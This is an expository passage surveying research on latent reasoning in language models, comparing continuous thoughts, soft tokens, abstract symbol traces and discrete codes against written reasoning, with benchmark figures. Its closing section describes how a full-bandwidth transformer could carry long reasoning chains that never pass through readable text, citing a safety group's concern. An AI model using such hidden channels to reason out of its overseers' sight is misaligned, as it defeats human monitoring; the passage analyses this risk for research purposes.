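Coconut's advantage on ProsQA gives little reason to expect that a large model would plan better in vectors. Most of that advantage appears without any vectors, and the version of Coconut that clearly searches in superposition has two to four layers. Larger models have more layers, so they can solve more problems of this size in one pass. A harder planning test might make continuous thoughts necessary again, but training would then have to teach the model a search that the 8- and 12-layer models failed to learn.

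The evidence from arithmetic is stronger, though it also weakens as models get larger. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on two larger models, with one thought per written step. Compared with answering directly, accuracy on GSM8k rose from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B. GPT-2 had gained 17.6 points, but with two thoughts per step and longer training. Hao and colleagues gave no scores for written reasoning in the larger models. They suggest the gains are smaller partly because these models have had far more training on language, which makes the switch to vectors harder.

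CODI kept more of its benefit. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning and 30.9% for answering directly. It recovered about 80% of the gain from writing out the steps, down from 98% on GPT-2. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, it did slightly better than written reasoning with GPT-2 and worse than written reasoning with Llama.

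The questions in these tests have short answers that are easy to check, and none involves an open-ended task such as writing a program or carrying out a research project. Both methods also learn from written solutions, so a person or another model must already have solved the training problems in words. Six thoughts is also a very short chain. In CODI, the first thought is corrected only by a signal that travels back from the answer through all the later thoughts, and Shen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem on tasks that need longer chains.

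## Soft tokens: feeding back a mixture of words

Coconut and CODI need training because a model's bottom layer has learned to take word embeddings as input, and a hidden state from the top layer is a different kind of vector. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) skipped this training and fed QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, its own hidden states. It solved none of the 2024 AIME problems and always ran to the limit of 32,768 steps. Their alternative, which needs no training, is to feed the model the average of its word embeddings, weighted by how likely each word is to come next. Researchers call this average a *soft token* and an ordinary sampled token a *hard token*.

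### Averaging the candidates

If pₖ is the probability the model gives to word k, and eₖ is that word's embedding, the next input is

e = Σₖ pₖ eₖ

Suppose the candidates are "add", "multiply" and "subtract", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The soft token is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (0.5, 0.3)

A hard token would be (1, 0) six times out of ten and would contain no information about the other two words. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the soft token would be (0.97, 0.01), almost the same as the hard one. The two methods therefore differ only where the model is uncertain. In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues, the soft tokens were close to single words during exact calculations and more mixed where the model was deciding what to do next. The software averages only the 10 or 15 most likely words.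 The model still writes its final answer in hard tokens.

The theoretical argument for the method is that it approximates an average over all the chains the model might have written. Instead of following each word separately and averaging the results, the model averages the words and follows the result:

Σₖ pₖ · P(answer | word k) ≈ P(answer | Σₖ pₖ eₖ)

The two sides would be equal if the model responded linearly to its input, but a transformer doesn't. Say "add" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while "multiply" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the right answer 10% of the time. The left side is 58%. If the model treats the mixture as "add" alone, the right side is 90%.

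Zhang and colleagues tested three models without further training. Average single-attempt accuracy on four sets of maths and science questions rose from 83.8% to 86.3% for QwQ-32B, from 81.3% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and from 81.3% to 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The gains on three programming benchmarks were 0.5 to 0.9 points. Correct solutions were 12% to 22% shorter on average.

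Some of this came from a stopping rule. The models had not been trained on soft tokens, and long chains tended to degenerate into repetition, so the software ended the reasoning once the model had been very confident for a set number of steps in a row. QwQ-32B solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems with this rule and 22 without it, compared with an average of 23 with hard tokens. The hard-token baselines had no such rule, and Zhang and colleagues report results for the settings of the rule that worked best.

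### Following the likeliest word

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran the same software on three 32-billion-parameter models but let each model end its own reasoning. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, averaged over eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming.

| Model | Hard tokens, sampled | Hard tokens, always the likeliest | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with random noise |
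|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampled hard tokens on all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues took nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared what the model predicted next after the full mixture, the most likely word alone, and the second most likely word alone. The mixture and the most likely word led to almost identical predictions, while the second most likely word often led to completely different ones.

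This proves little on its own, because at most steps the most likely word makes up nearly the whole mixture. In a second, more informative test, the researchers chose points where the top two words led in different directions, set their weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4, and checked which words were most likely given each layer's hidden state. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first word's continuation took over and the second's faded. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues similarly found that replacing a soft token with its most likely word every 50 steps hardly changed the model's internal states.

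A chain of soft tokens therefore closely resembles the chain the model would produce by always choosing its most likely word. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the texts. They attribute it to both the transformer architecture and its training, in which every input is a single word.

To fix this, they made the mixture random with the Gumbel-softmax method described earlier. It randomly changes the weights at each step, so a less likely word sometimes gets the most weight. As the last column of the table shows, this does slightly better than hard tokens on every model.

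### Attempts that differ

Random choices matter even more in reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each question, and the software compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

If three of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.375, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes the choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. With plain soft tokens, all eight chains of reasoning would be identical, so the attempts could differ only in the wording of the answer, and training could not favor the reasoning that works.

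Like Coconut's hidden states, a soft token has no probability for training to raise or lower. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) lists this as one of the two problems any such method has to solve. *TARPO* (2026) sorts the solutions into those that add noise to a continuous vector and those that still draw discrete words and then combine them. Its own method trains the model to choose between a hard and a soft step each time.

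Researchers measure accuracy in two ways. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one attempt is right. Many-attempt accuracy, such as pass@32, is the share of questions the model gets right at least once in 32 attempts. A model that keeps making the same mistakes can have a high pass@1 but gain little from more attempts.

### Noise with and without a mixture

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, added bell-shaped noise to the soft token, with a standard deviation σ of about a third of the typical size of an embedding. This makes the attempts differ and gives each noisy vector ê a log-probability of

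−‖ê − e‖² / 2σ² + constant

If the noise moves the mixture from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2) and the attempt succeeds, training shifts the mixture towards (0.6, 0.2). Unlike Coconut, the method needs no written solutions and can train chains of hundreds of steps.

They compared three kinds of training. "Hard" uses ordinary sampling. "Soft" uses a mixture plus noise. "Fuzzy" adds the same noise but uses a temperature so low that the mixture is practically one word, which shows the effect of the noise without the mixture. They then ran every trained model with each kind of token. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.2 3B, trained on one set of competition problems (MATH) and tested on 500 others. Single attempts used no randomness in the reasoning.

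| Training | One attempt, hard tokens in use | One attempt, soft tokens in use | 32 attempts, hard tokens in use | 32 attempts, soft tokens in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 37.2 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Hard | 49.1 | 48.1 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Fuzzy | 48.5 | 45.6 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| Soft | 44.5 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 80.2 |

Models performed better when run with hard tokens, even if they were trained on soft ones. Butt and colleagues conclude that it is best to train a model with soft or fuzzy tokens and then run it with hard ones. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), which developed a similar method at the same time, singles out this result as a difference between the two.

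With many attempts, soft training beat hard training by 3.5 points but was only level with the untrained model. It preserved variety that hard training destroyed, but created hardly any. Fuzzy training preserved nearly as much, so the noise probably contributed more than the mixture. All the models sampled their hard tokens at the same temperature. Because hard training makes a model more confident, a higher temperature might have restored some of its lost variety. On Qwen 2.5 3B, soft training's many-attempt advantage over hard training was under a point on the same test and disappeared on harder problems.

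Butt and colleagues saw the most dramatic result with Llama 3.1 8B, which already did well on grade-school problems before they trained it on more. After hard training, its accuracy on the competition problems fell from 44.4% to 20.2% with a single attempt and from 79.8% to 45.4% with 32. After fuzzy or soft training, it scored about 45% with a single attempt and 83% to 84% with 32. The noise seems to have kept the model from specialising too narrowly, much as noise kept Kharitonov's communicating networks from memorising false labels.

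Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that adding noise to the embedding makes it hard to assign credit. A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has numbers, so many different changes in the word probabilities could move the mixture from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2), and there is no way to tell which of them helped. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities instead. Each word then has its own noisy score, and the software can calculate how likely that score was and adjust the word's probability directly.

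They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them on five maths benchmarks with models trained by ordinary GRPO. Their single-attempt accuracy was on average 0.13 points higher, practically a tie. They were 2.19 points better at finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, and also beat the untrained models on this measure. But when the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave its most common answer from 32 attempts, it scored 75.5%, well above the 70.9% after ordinary GRPO but almost the same as the 75.4% the untrained model scored with hard tokens.

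These soft tokens were usually close to single words. Zheng and colleagues set the Gumbel temperature to 0.1, so two words whose noisy scores differ by 0.5 would get weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. When they raised the temperature to 0.25, which would give the same two words 88% and 12%, training collapsed. They suspect that the inputs had moved too far from those the model could process.

### Drawing several words at once

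Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, keep the ordinary random draw but make it several times per step. The model draws K words independently, usually three, and feeds back a combination of their embeddings. In the earlier example, it might draw "add", "add" and "multiply", whose simple average is (0.67, 0.33). Another attempt might include "subtract". Where the model is confident, all three draws are usually the same word, and the step reduces to an ordinary token. The log-probability of a step is the sum over its draws, so standard reinforcement learning applies without any added noise:

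log P(step) = log p(word₁) + … + log p(word_K)

The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six maths benchmarks. After training with combined tokens, the 7B model's single-attempt accuracy averaged 41.6%, compared with 37.7% after the same training with hard tokens. Most of this advantage existed before training. The untrained model scored 40.5% when it combined three draws and 35.8% with hard tokens, so reinforcement learning improved the combined-token results less than the hard-token ones. Combining two draws per step gave most of the benefit.

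A limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of this. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7B model scored 15.7% with hard tokens under that limit, while Zheng and colleagues measured 55.7% for the same model with a limit of 32,768. Many of the shorter attempts must have reached the limit before finishing. Combined tokens shortened the chains, which would help under a tight limit even if the reasoning were no better. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit for hard tokens to 5,120, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.6%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. In Wu's and Zheng's experiments, which allowed long chains, soft tokens gained about a point at most.

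The difference was larger with many attempts. On AIME 2025, the trained 7B model solved about 55% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, while the one trained on hard tokens levelled off around 40%. The gap is four or five problems out of 30, under the same tight limit. Tang and colleagues argue that combined tokens explore more because K draws have K times the entropy of one. But the model receives only the combination of the draws, and the variance of an average falls as K grows. With enough draws, the average becomes the fixed mixture of Soft Thinking, and no exploration is left. A small K is a compromise between variety across attempts and breadth within each one.

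### Packing successive words into one vector

The mixtures so far combine alternative words for a single position. In *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026), a mixture represents several words in a row. *MUX* trains a model to compress a written solution into a few vectors, one per step. Like Coconut, the trained model passes on hidden states, but training requires each hidden state to produce a particular mixture of the words in its step when read through the model's output layer.

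The weights record the order. In the default version, each word gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before. For "5 − 3", the weights after scaling are 0.37 for 5, 0.33 for the minus sign and 0.30 for 3. For "3 − 5", the weights of 5 and 3 are swapped. Equal weights would make the two expressions indistinguishable. A word that occurs twice gets the sum of its two weights, and the original order can be recovered as long as no two sets of positions have the same total weight.

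The researchers tested MUX on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, with two sets of training solutions and four sets of arithmetic problems. It had the best single-attempt accuracy of any latent method in all 32 comparisons, and beat written reasoning in 15. On GSM8k, GPT-2 scored 48.1% with MUX, about four points more than with written steps or CODI. The larger models still did better with written steps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.7% with them and 68.1% with MUX. Even 71.7% is low for written reasoning, because the training solutions were terse equations. In Butt's experiments, the instruction-tuned version of this model scored 82.6% when it reasoned in its own words, before any extra training.

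Results on search tasks give more direct evidence on whether a mixture can hold alternatives. In one task, the model had to put a plus or minus sign before each of several numbers so that the total was as small as possible without being negative. It had one latent step per number, too few to try the combinations one at a time. MUX got 99.6% right, Coconut 92.8%, written reasoning 84.6% and answering directly 68.4%. On a yes-or-no version of the Game of 24, which asks whether five given numbers can make 24, MUX scored 88.7% and written reasoning 84.3%. Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that such vectors can represent every state a search has reached, which extends the superposition argument made for Coconut. Like Coconut's, MUX's reasoning is deterministic, and the main results don't include scores for many attempts per problem.

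### What choosing a word contributes

Sampling one word discards the other candidates, but it also lets different attempts follow different paths. The scores in Wu's table roughly separate these effects. Plain soft tokens, which keep the candidates but lose the random choice, scored 2.3 to 6.4 points below sampled hard tokens. Soft tokens with added noise, which restores the random choice and keeps some of the mixture, scored 0.4 to 1.1 points above sampled hard tokens. This suggests that the random choice is worth several points and the discarded words about one. QwQ-32B is a partial exception because it did as well when it always wrote its most likely word as when it sampled, so the unfamiliar input must explain its losses with plain soft tokens.

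The results from reinforcement learning are similar. Fuzzy tokens, which contain almost no mixture, kept nearly all the variety of soft ones, and Zheng's method trained stably only when one word dominated the mixture. But noise around a single embedding also produced useful exploration, without any choice between words, so a latent reasoner could get the same benefit if its vectors were random.

Most of these experiments gave a mixture to a model that had learned to read one word at a time. Such a model largely ignores all but one of the words, so the experiments are a poor guide to what a model could do with the other candidates if it had learned to use them. MUX suggests that training can teach this for small search problems. Zheng and colleagues noticed that after their training, some soft tokens gave high weights to both "Yeah" and "No", which might mean that the model was keeping two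 lines of reasoning open. Their accuracy scores don't show whether it used the less likely one.

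## Abstract tokens: discrete reasoning without language

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in strings of discrete symbols that belong to no human language, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract-CoT). This is the opposite of soft tokens, which keep the vocabulary but give up the discrete choice. If a model reasons as well in these symbols as in English, the words themselves contribute little, but if it reasons much worse, something about language was helping.

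### A vocabulary that starts out empty

The method adds 64 new tokens to the vocabulary, with names such as "F" and "BA". After reading a question, the model writes a trace of up to 128 tokens using only the new ones, a restriction known as *constrained decoding*. It then replies in ordinary text.

The new tokens have random embeddings, so at first they are useless to the model. A warm-up of three rounds gives them a use. Each round has two phases:

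1. The model trains on a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the correct reply, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution, but a mask stops the reply from doing so. Anything the reply needs from the solution has to come through the abstract positions.
2. The researchers take the written solution away. The model produces an abstract trace from the question alone, then trains on that trace followed by the correct reply. This is called *self-distillation*, because the model learns from its own traces.

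The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. Another language model grades the replies from 0 to 10, and training adjusts the probabilities of both the trace and the reply.

The symbols are not the only channel during the warm-up. In the first round the software picks them at random, so they convey almost nothing about the solution except roughly how long its steps are. The reply can still learn from the solution because it attends to the hidden states at the abstract positions, and these have already attended to the solution. Ramji and colleagues state the limit on this route as an inequality:

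I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

C is the written solution, Y the reply, X the question, Z the symbols and H the hidden states at the abstract positions. The left side measures how much the solution reveals about the reply to someone who already knows the question and the symbols. All of that information has to pass through H, which consists of vectors. A choice among 64 symbols conveys at most six bits, so the continuous channel is wider in this phase.

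At inference, the model has no written solution to attend to, and its hidden states depend only on the question and the earlier symbols. But the abstract positions can still help the way filler dots do, so a good score doesn't show that the choice of symbols matters.

### Accuracy against written reasoning

The table compares models trained with Abstract-CoT to the same models trained to reason in writing. Both versions were trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts.

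| Model | MATH-500, written | MATH-500, abstract | AlpacaEval, written | AlpacaEval, abstract | HotpotQA, written | HotpotQA, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.2 | 89.8 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 53.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0 | 94.6 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 62.1 |

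The abstract version is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, and no gap is larger than 2.4 points. It also generates far fewer tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,671 tokens with written reasoning and 144 with abstract tokens. The paper's headline figure of 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens comes from these counts, although both include the reply. The reduction was about fourfold on HotpotQA and twofold on AlpacaEval, where the reply makes up more of the output.

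Some of the reasoning may have moved into the reply. When asked for the altitude of a triangle, the model named Heron's formula, gave the area and did the division in its reply. In another example, it was asked to count the five-digit multiples of 5 whose digits add up to 20 and gave the correct number, 1116, with no working, while the written version needed a long calculation by cases.

On AIME 2025, the hardest test, Qwen3-8B with abstract tokens still wrote mostly ordinary text. It generated 3,438 tokens per problem, and at most 128 of them could have been abstract, so about 96% or more of the output was text. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% using written reasoning, which took 9,343 tokens. The result is mainly a comparison of less text with more text. Ramji and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, and both scores are well below what Zheng and colleagues measured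 for a 7B model with long written chains on the previous year's AIME.

The other training methods show how much the symbols add. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500:

| Training | Correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |
| Replies only, no reasoning | 85.8 | 394 |
| iCoT | 88.6 | 169 |
| Abstract-CoT, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 |
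| Abstract-CoT, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 |
| Abstract-CoT, both | 90.8 | 144 |
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 89.8 | 1,522 |
| Written reasoning, both | 92.6 | 1,671 |

iCoT puts nothing in place of the steps it removes, yet it comes out slightly ahead of Abstract-CoT's warm-up with about the same number of tokens. Across all four models and three benchmarks, the warm-up beats iCoT in ten of twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. So the symbols seem to add a little, but most of the shortening is possible without them. Ramji and colleagues didn't give iCoT or the replies-only model any reinforcement learning. Their own reinforcement learning also trains the wording of the reply, so the last 2.8 points on MATH-500 may not come from better traces.

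Varying the vocabulary size gives better evidence that the symbols matter. Ramji and colleagues tried every power of two from 1 to 512. Scores generally rose up to 64 symbols, then levelled off or fell slightly. If the abstract positions were only filler, the number of different symbols available shouldn't matter much.

Ramji and colleagues say that continuous methods lag behind written reasoning, but they don't test any. Their results show that a model can do without words in its reasoning trace on moderately hard problems, but not whether vectors would have done better or worse.

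### Shuffled and shortened traces

After reinforcement learning, the model used a few symbols very often and most rarely. Their frequencies roughly followed a *power law*, falling as a fixed power of rank. Word frequencies in human languages follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses certain symbols for common concepts.

A power-law distribution is weak evidence for that. Hitting the keys of a typewriter at random also produces "words" whose frequencies follow a power law. A model that trains on its own samples will tend to use its most common symbols more and more, whatever they stand for. Uneven use also reduces the information each symbol conveys. If 64 symbols followed Zipf's law exactly, with the second symbol half as common as the first and the third a third as common, each would convey about 4.9 bits on average instead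 of six.

In a more direct test, Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols in each trace, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. Before reinforcement learning, the drop was smaller, from 87.4% to 83.2%. Shuffling the steps of written reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points. Cutting traces off after 32 tokens lowered the abstract model's accuracy to 84.6% and the written model's from 92.6% to 80.8%.

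So the order matters, and more so after reinforcement learning. Ramji and colleagues call this evidence of compositional behaviour, but an arbitrary code can depend on order too. In the arbitrary code for boxes and circles described earlier, "ab" means blue circle and "ba" means blue box. Shuffled traces are also unlike anything in the training data, so they may simply disrupt the model. It scored 82.8% with shuffled traces, lower than the 85.8% of a model that had learned only from replies.

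Ramji and colleagues don't report a replacement test, in which the model is given a well-formed trace from a different question, or the same trace for every question. If accuracy held up, the symbols would be working as filler, whereas a collapse would mean the model uses their content. Other researchers have run such a test on a related method.

### Codes made from pictures of text

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* calls its method Discrete Latent Reasoning. The method makes its codes by compressing written solutions, so they carry content from the start. It first turns each solution into an image of a page. An image encoder built for reading documents summarises the page in a few vectors, and the method rounds each vector to one of 10,000 codes in a codebook. A decoder learns to recover the text from the codes alone. The method then adds the codes to the language model's vocabulary,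 and the model learns to produce them between the question and its answer.

The paper makes three arguments against continuous latents:

- They are slow to train, for the reasons seen with Coconut, and it isn't clear how to reward a single step.
- Small errors build up from step to step.
- People can't read them.

The first argument is the best supported. Discrete Latent Reasoning converts all its training solutions into codes beforehand, so it can use parallel teacher forcing. Standard reinforcement learning also works, and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 48.0% to 63.3%. Part of this gain came from an extra reward for the reasoning itself, which the model earned if a second, frozen model could reach the right answer with the help of text decoded from the codes. Without this reward, accuracy was 59.6%. As with Coconut, the argument about errors is less convincing because the chains are short.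 Here they average about five codes per problem.

The comparison with continuous methods looks one-sided at first. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, including two continuous methods that also learn from images of text, Render-of-Thought and *CALR*, which was published a few months later (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The average covers four sets of arithmetic problems.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Average (%) | Reasoning steps or tokens |
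|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 26.2 | 47.8 | 0 |
| Coconut | 16.1 | 30.6 | 6 |
| CODI | 7.1 | 9.4 | 6 |
| Render-of-Thought | 37.8 | 55.5 | 32 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, imitation only | 48.0 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 63.2 | 5.4 |
| CALR | 63.8 | 64.4 | 32 |
| Written reasoning | 81.2 | 79.3 | 108.4 |

The scores for Coconut and CODI can't be a fair measure of those methods. Both are lower than the score for answering directly, and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* took its baseline results from earlier papers instead of running the methods itself. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it lists CODI at 13.3% on GSM8K and Discrete Latent Reasoning at 43.4%, but Shen and colleagues got 55.6% using CODI with a Llama model of that size. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but with a 42-point gap for the same method, the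 comparison is weak evidence about discrete versus continuous reasoning.

CALR is more competitive. It uses continuous vectors without reinforcement learning and does slightly better than the full discrete method, though with six times as many steps. On MATH-500, CALR leads the discrete method by 1.7 points with an 8B model and trails it by 1.3 with a 4B model. Wei and colleagues' results undercut the claim that latents need to be discrete to train well. A continuous method can also have targets to imitate if it gets them from the same images.

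### Codes that the answer ignores

Wei and colleagues also ran the replacement test. They rebuilt the imitation-only version of Discrete Latent Reasoning, which solved 53% of 300 grade-school problems. Its accuracy stayed at about 53% when it received another problem's codes or the same codes for every problem. Accuracy was 52% with random codes and 51% with no codes. When they hid the question but kept the codes, accuracy fell to 1%.

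So the model answered from the question without using the codes, even though a decoder could recover sensible intermediate steps from them. Learning to produce the codes may still have helped, because the 51% without them is about twice what answer-only training gives, although on a different sample of problems. Coconut's curriculum had a similar effect on ProsQA, where most of the gain remained without the continuous thoughts.

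Researchers with a rival method ran this test on a reproduction, and they did not include the version trained with reinforcement learning. That version may rely more on its codes. Forcing it to stop after four codes lowered its average accuracy by 12.4 points, though some of the drop may have occurred because an interrupted trace is unfamiliar input.

The decoded text gives another reason for doubt. A code from a set of 10,000 conveys at most 13.3 bits, so the six or so codes for a typical GSM8K problem convey at most about 84 bits. That is too little to specify all the names, numbers and units in a solution of over 100 tokens, and the decoder gets some of them wrong, turning "Eliza" into "Ethan" and metres into miles. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* treats such errors as harmless. But in one example, about a lemon tree that yields over two million lemons a year, the decoded steps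 multiply the wrong numbers and never reach an answer. The model still answers correctly that the tree pays for itself in one year, as one would expect if the answer didn't come from the codes.

Continuous latents have the same problem. When Wei and colleagues removed Render-of-Thought's vectors, its score fell from 43% to 1%, but it still got 42% with vectors from another problem. The model's score depended on having vectors in those positions, but hardly on what they contained. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that four models which reason about pictures in vectors did about as well when those vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) found more variation. Setting one model's vectors to zero lowered its spatial planning score from 76% to 52%, while replacing another model's vectors with random ones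 made little difference.

There is also evidence for continuous latents. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which shares several authors with the paper on discrete codes, moved whole sequences of continuous latents from one problem (the donor) to another. This shifted answers towards the donor problem's answer more reliably than moving written reasoning did.

Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to training, because a model that can always draw on the question when answering isn't forced to use the latents. CALR therefore trains its vectors with a reader that has to work out the answer from them without access to the question. Swapping CALR's vectors between problems lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the model still had access to the question. The mask in Abstract-CoT hides the written solution from the reply but not the question, so the model could still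 learn to answer from the question without using the abstract tokens.

### Keeping some of the words

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compresses only the beginning of a written solution, replacing every 16 tokens with one of 1,024 codes, and leaves the rest in English. The number of tokens replaced varies randomly from 0 to 256 during training, so the model is trained on many mixtures of codes and text.

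The mixture beat text-only reasoning with all three Llama models tested. Averaged over seven sets of maths problems, the 8B model scored 37.9% with the mixture and 33.4% with text alone, while the 1B model scored 17.8% and 14.1%. The mixture also shortened the reasoning by about 17%. The largest gain, 13.3 points on a Chinese university entrance exam, amounts to four questions out of 30.

Su and colleagues also trained a small model to find routes through mazes with locked doors. The baseline learned from full written records of a search, including the dead ends, a comparison missing from the Coconut experiments. The model using codes reached the goal in at least one of ten attempts in 62.8% of mazes, compared with 43% for the baseline. The records with codes were less than a third as long, which may have made them easier to learn.

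When codes replaced all of the reasoning text, the 8B model's average fell from 37.9% to 15.0%, not far above the 9.6% it got without any reasoning. Introducing the codes gradually gave 15.8%, but replacing only about half of the text, in randomly chosen chunks, gave 36.3%. Su and colleagues think the remaining text helps the model connect the unfamiliar codes to what it learned in pretraining.

Capacity may be part of the explanation. A choice among 1,024 codes conveys ten bits, less than a single word-piece can, yet each code has to stand for 16 word-pieces. A code can indicate the kind of step, such as "add the two prices", more easily than its result. If some text is left, the model can write the results there. Replacing all the text with codes from a much larger codebook could help to separate the two explanations, but Su and colleagues didn't try it.

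### What a model loses with the words

Much of what makes written reasoning convenient to train doesn't depend on language. All three methods keep parallel teacher forcing, and reinforcement learning needs no added noise. Each symbol also has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a model can reuse it in new contexts. However, the power law and the shuffling test don't show that models reuse symbols the way people reuse words.

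A language model is pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, but none of them are in its new symbols. Butt and colleagues improved a model's reasoning in words by reinforcement learning alone, with no written solutions to copy. This failed with invented symbols. Abstract-CoT without its warm-up scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the untrained model. Discrete Latent Reasoning without its imitation stage scored 21.4% on GSM8K, below the 26.2% for answering directly. Leaving out even the short first stage, which fits the new codes to the model's existing embeddings, lowered its score from 63.3% to 49.6%.

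These methods make up for the loss by learning from written solutions, so they depend on language during training even though the finished model reasons partly or wholly without it. Reinforcement learning could in principle move the symbols further from their origins in those solutions, since it rewards any trace that leads to a good reply. In Abstract-CoT it changed how often the model used each symbol, but the paper doesn't establish what any of them stands for.

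Abstract tokens also lack the human meaning of words. A person can count Abstract-CoT's symbols, compare traces and notice unusual ones more easily than with vectors, but there is no dictionary for looking the symbols up. The other two methods come with decoders that turn codes into English. These translations need checking, because Wei and colleagues' test shows that a decoder can produce a plausible solution from codes that had no effect on the answer.

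## The full-bandwidth transformer: tokens and hidden states together

Coconut, soft tokens and abstract tokens all replace written words. The *full-bandwidth transformer*, which Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton described in August 2026, keeps them. It samples a token at every step as usual, then feeds both the token and the top-layer hidden state back to the bottom of the stack. If a vector can carry something useful that a word can't, this design should benefit from it while still sampling discrete tokens.

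### A gate set by the token

At each step, the model combines the new token's embedding, e, with the top-layer state, h, from which it sampled that token:

input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The left half supplies the content of the hidden state, and the right half turns the token into a gate that scales each number in that content. Suppose W_H · h is (2, −1). A token whose gate is (0.9, 0.1) changes this to (1.8, −0.1), while a token whose gate is (0.2, 0.8) changes it to (0.4, −0.8).

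The token therefore affects the next input only through the gate. Wang and colleagues worried that if they simply added the two vectors, the model would learn to ignore the hidden state and keep using the token alone. They saw no sign of this in their smaller experiment, which used a model with 950 million parameters, and adding the vectors worked about as well as the gate.

In the earlier example of 7 × 8 + 5, the bottom layers now receive the "56" together with any work that the top layers have already done on the addition. To check that this work reaches the bottom layers, Wang and colleagues used sequences that set a variable to 0 or 1, continued with irrelevant operations, and always ended in the same colon. They trained a simple classifier to read the variable from the vectors at that colon. At the bottom of an ordinary stack, its accuracy was no better than chance, because the input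 was the same colon every time. With feedback, its accuracy there was 100%. They point out that this shows the information is available at the bottom, but not that the model uses it.

### Total depth and hidden depth

According to Wang and colleagues, the feedback adds bandwidth but essentially no serial depth. The hidden state takes the same route as the sampled token but carries more information. Their model has 24 layers, so 200 tokens allow a chain of 4,800 layer computations, the same as in an ordinary 24-layer transformer.

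*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a measure that gives a different result because it counts only the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, every route from the top layer back to the first runs through a token, so the longest hidden chain is a single pass of 24 layers, however much the model writes. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the hidden state can bypass every token, so the hidden chain can be the full 4,800 layers long even though the model also writes tokens. Redwood Research lists scaled-up full-bandwidth transformers among the architectures that worry it most, because they could carry hidden reasoning through an entire context window.

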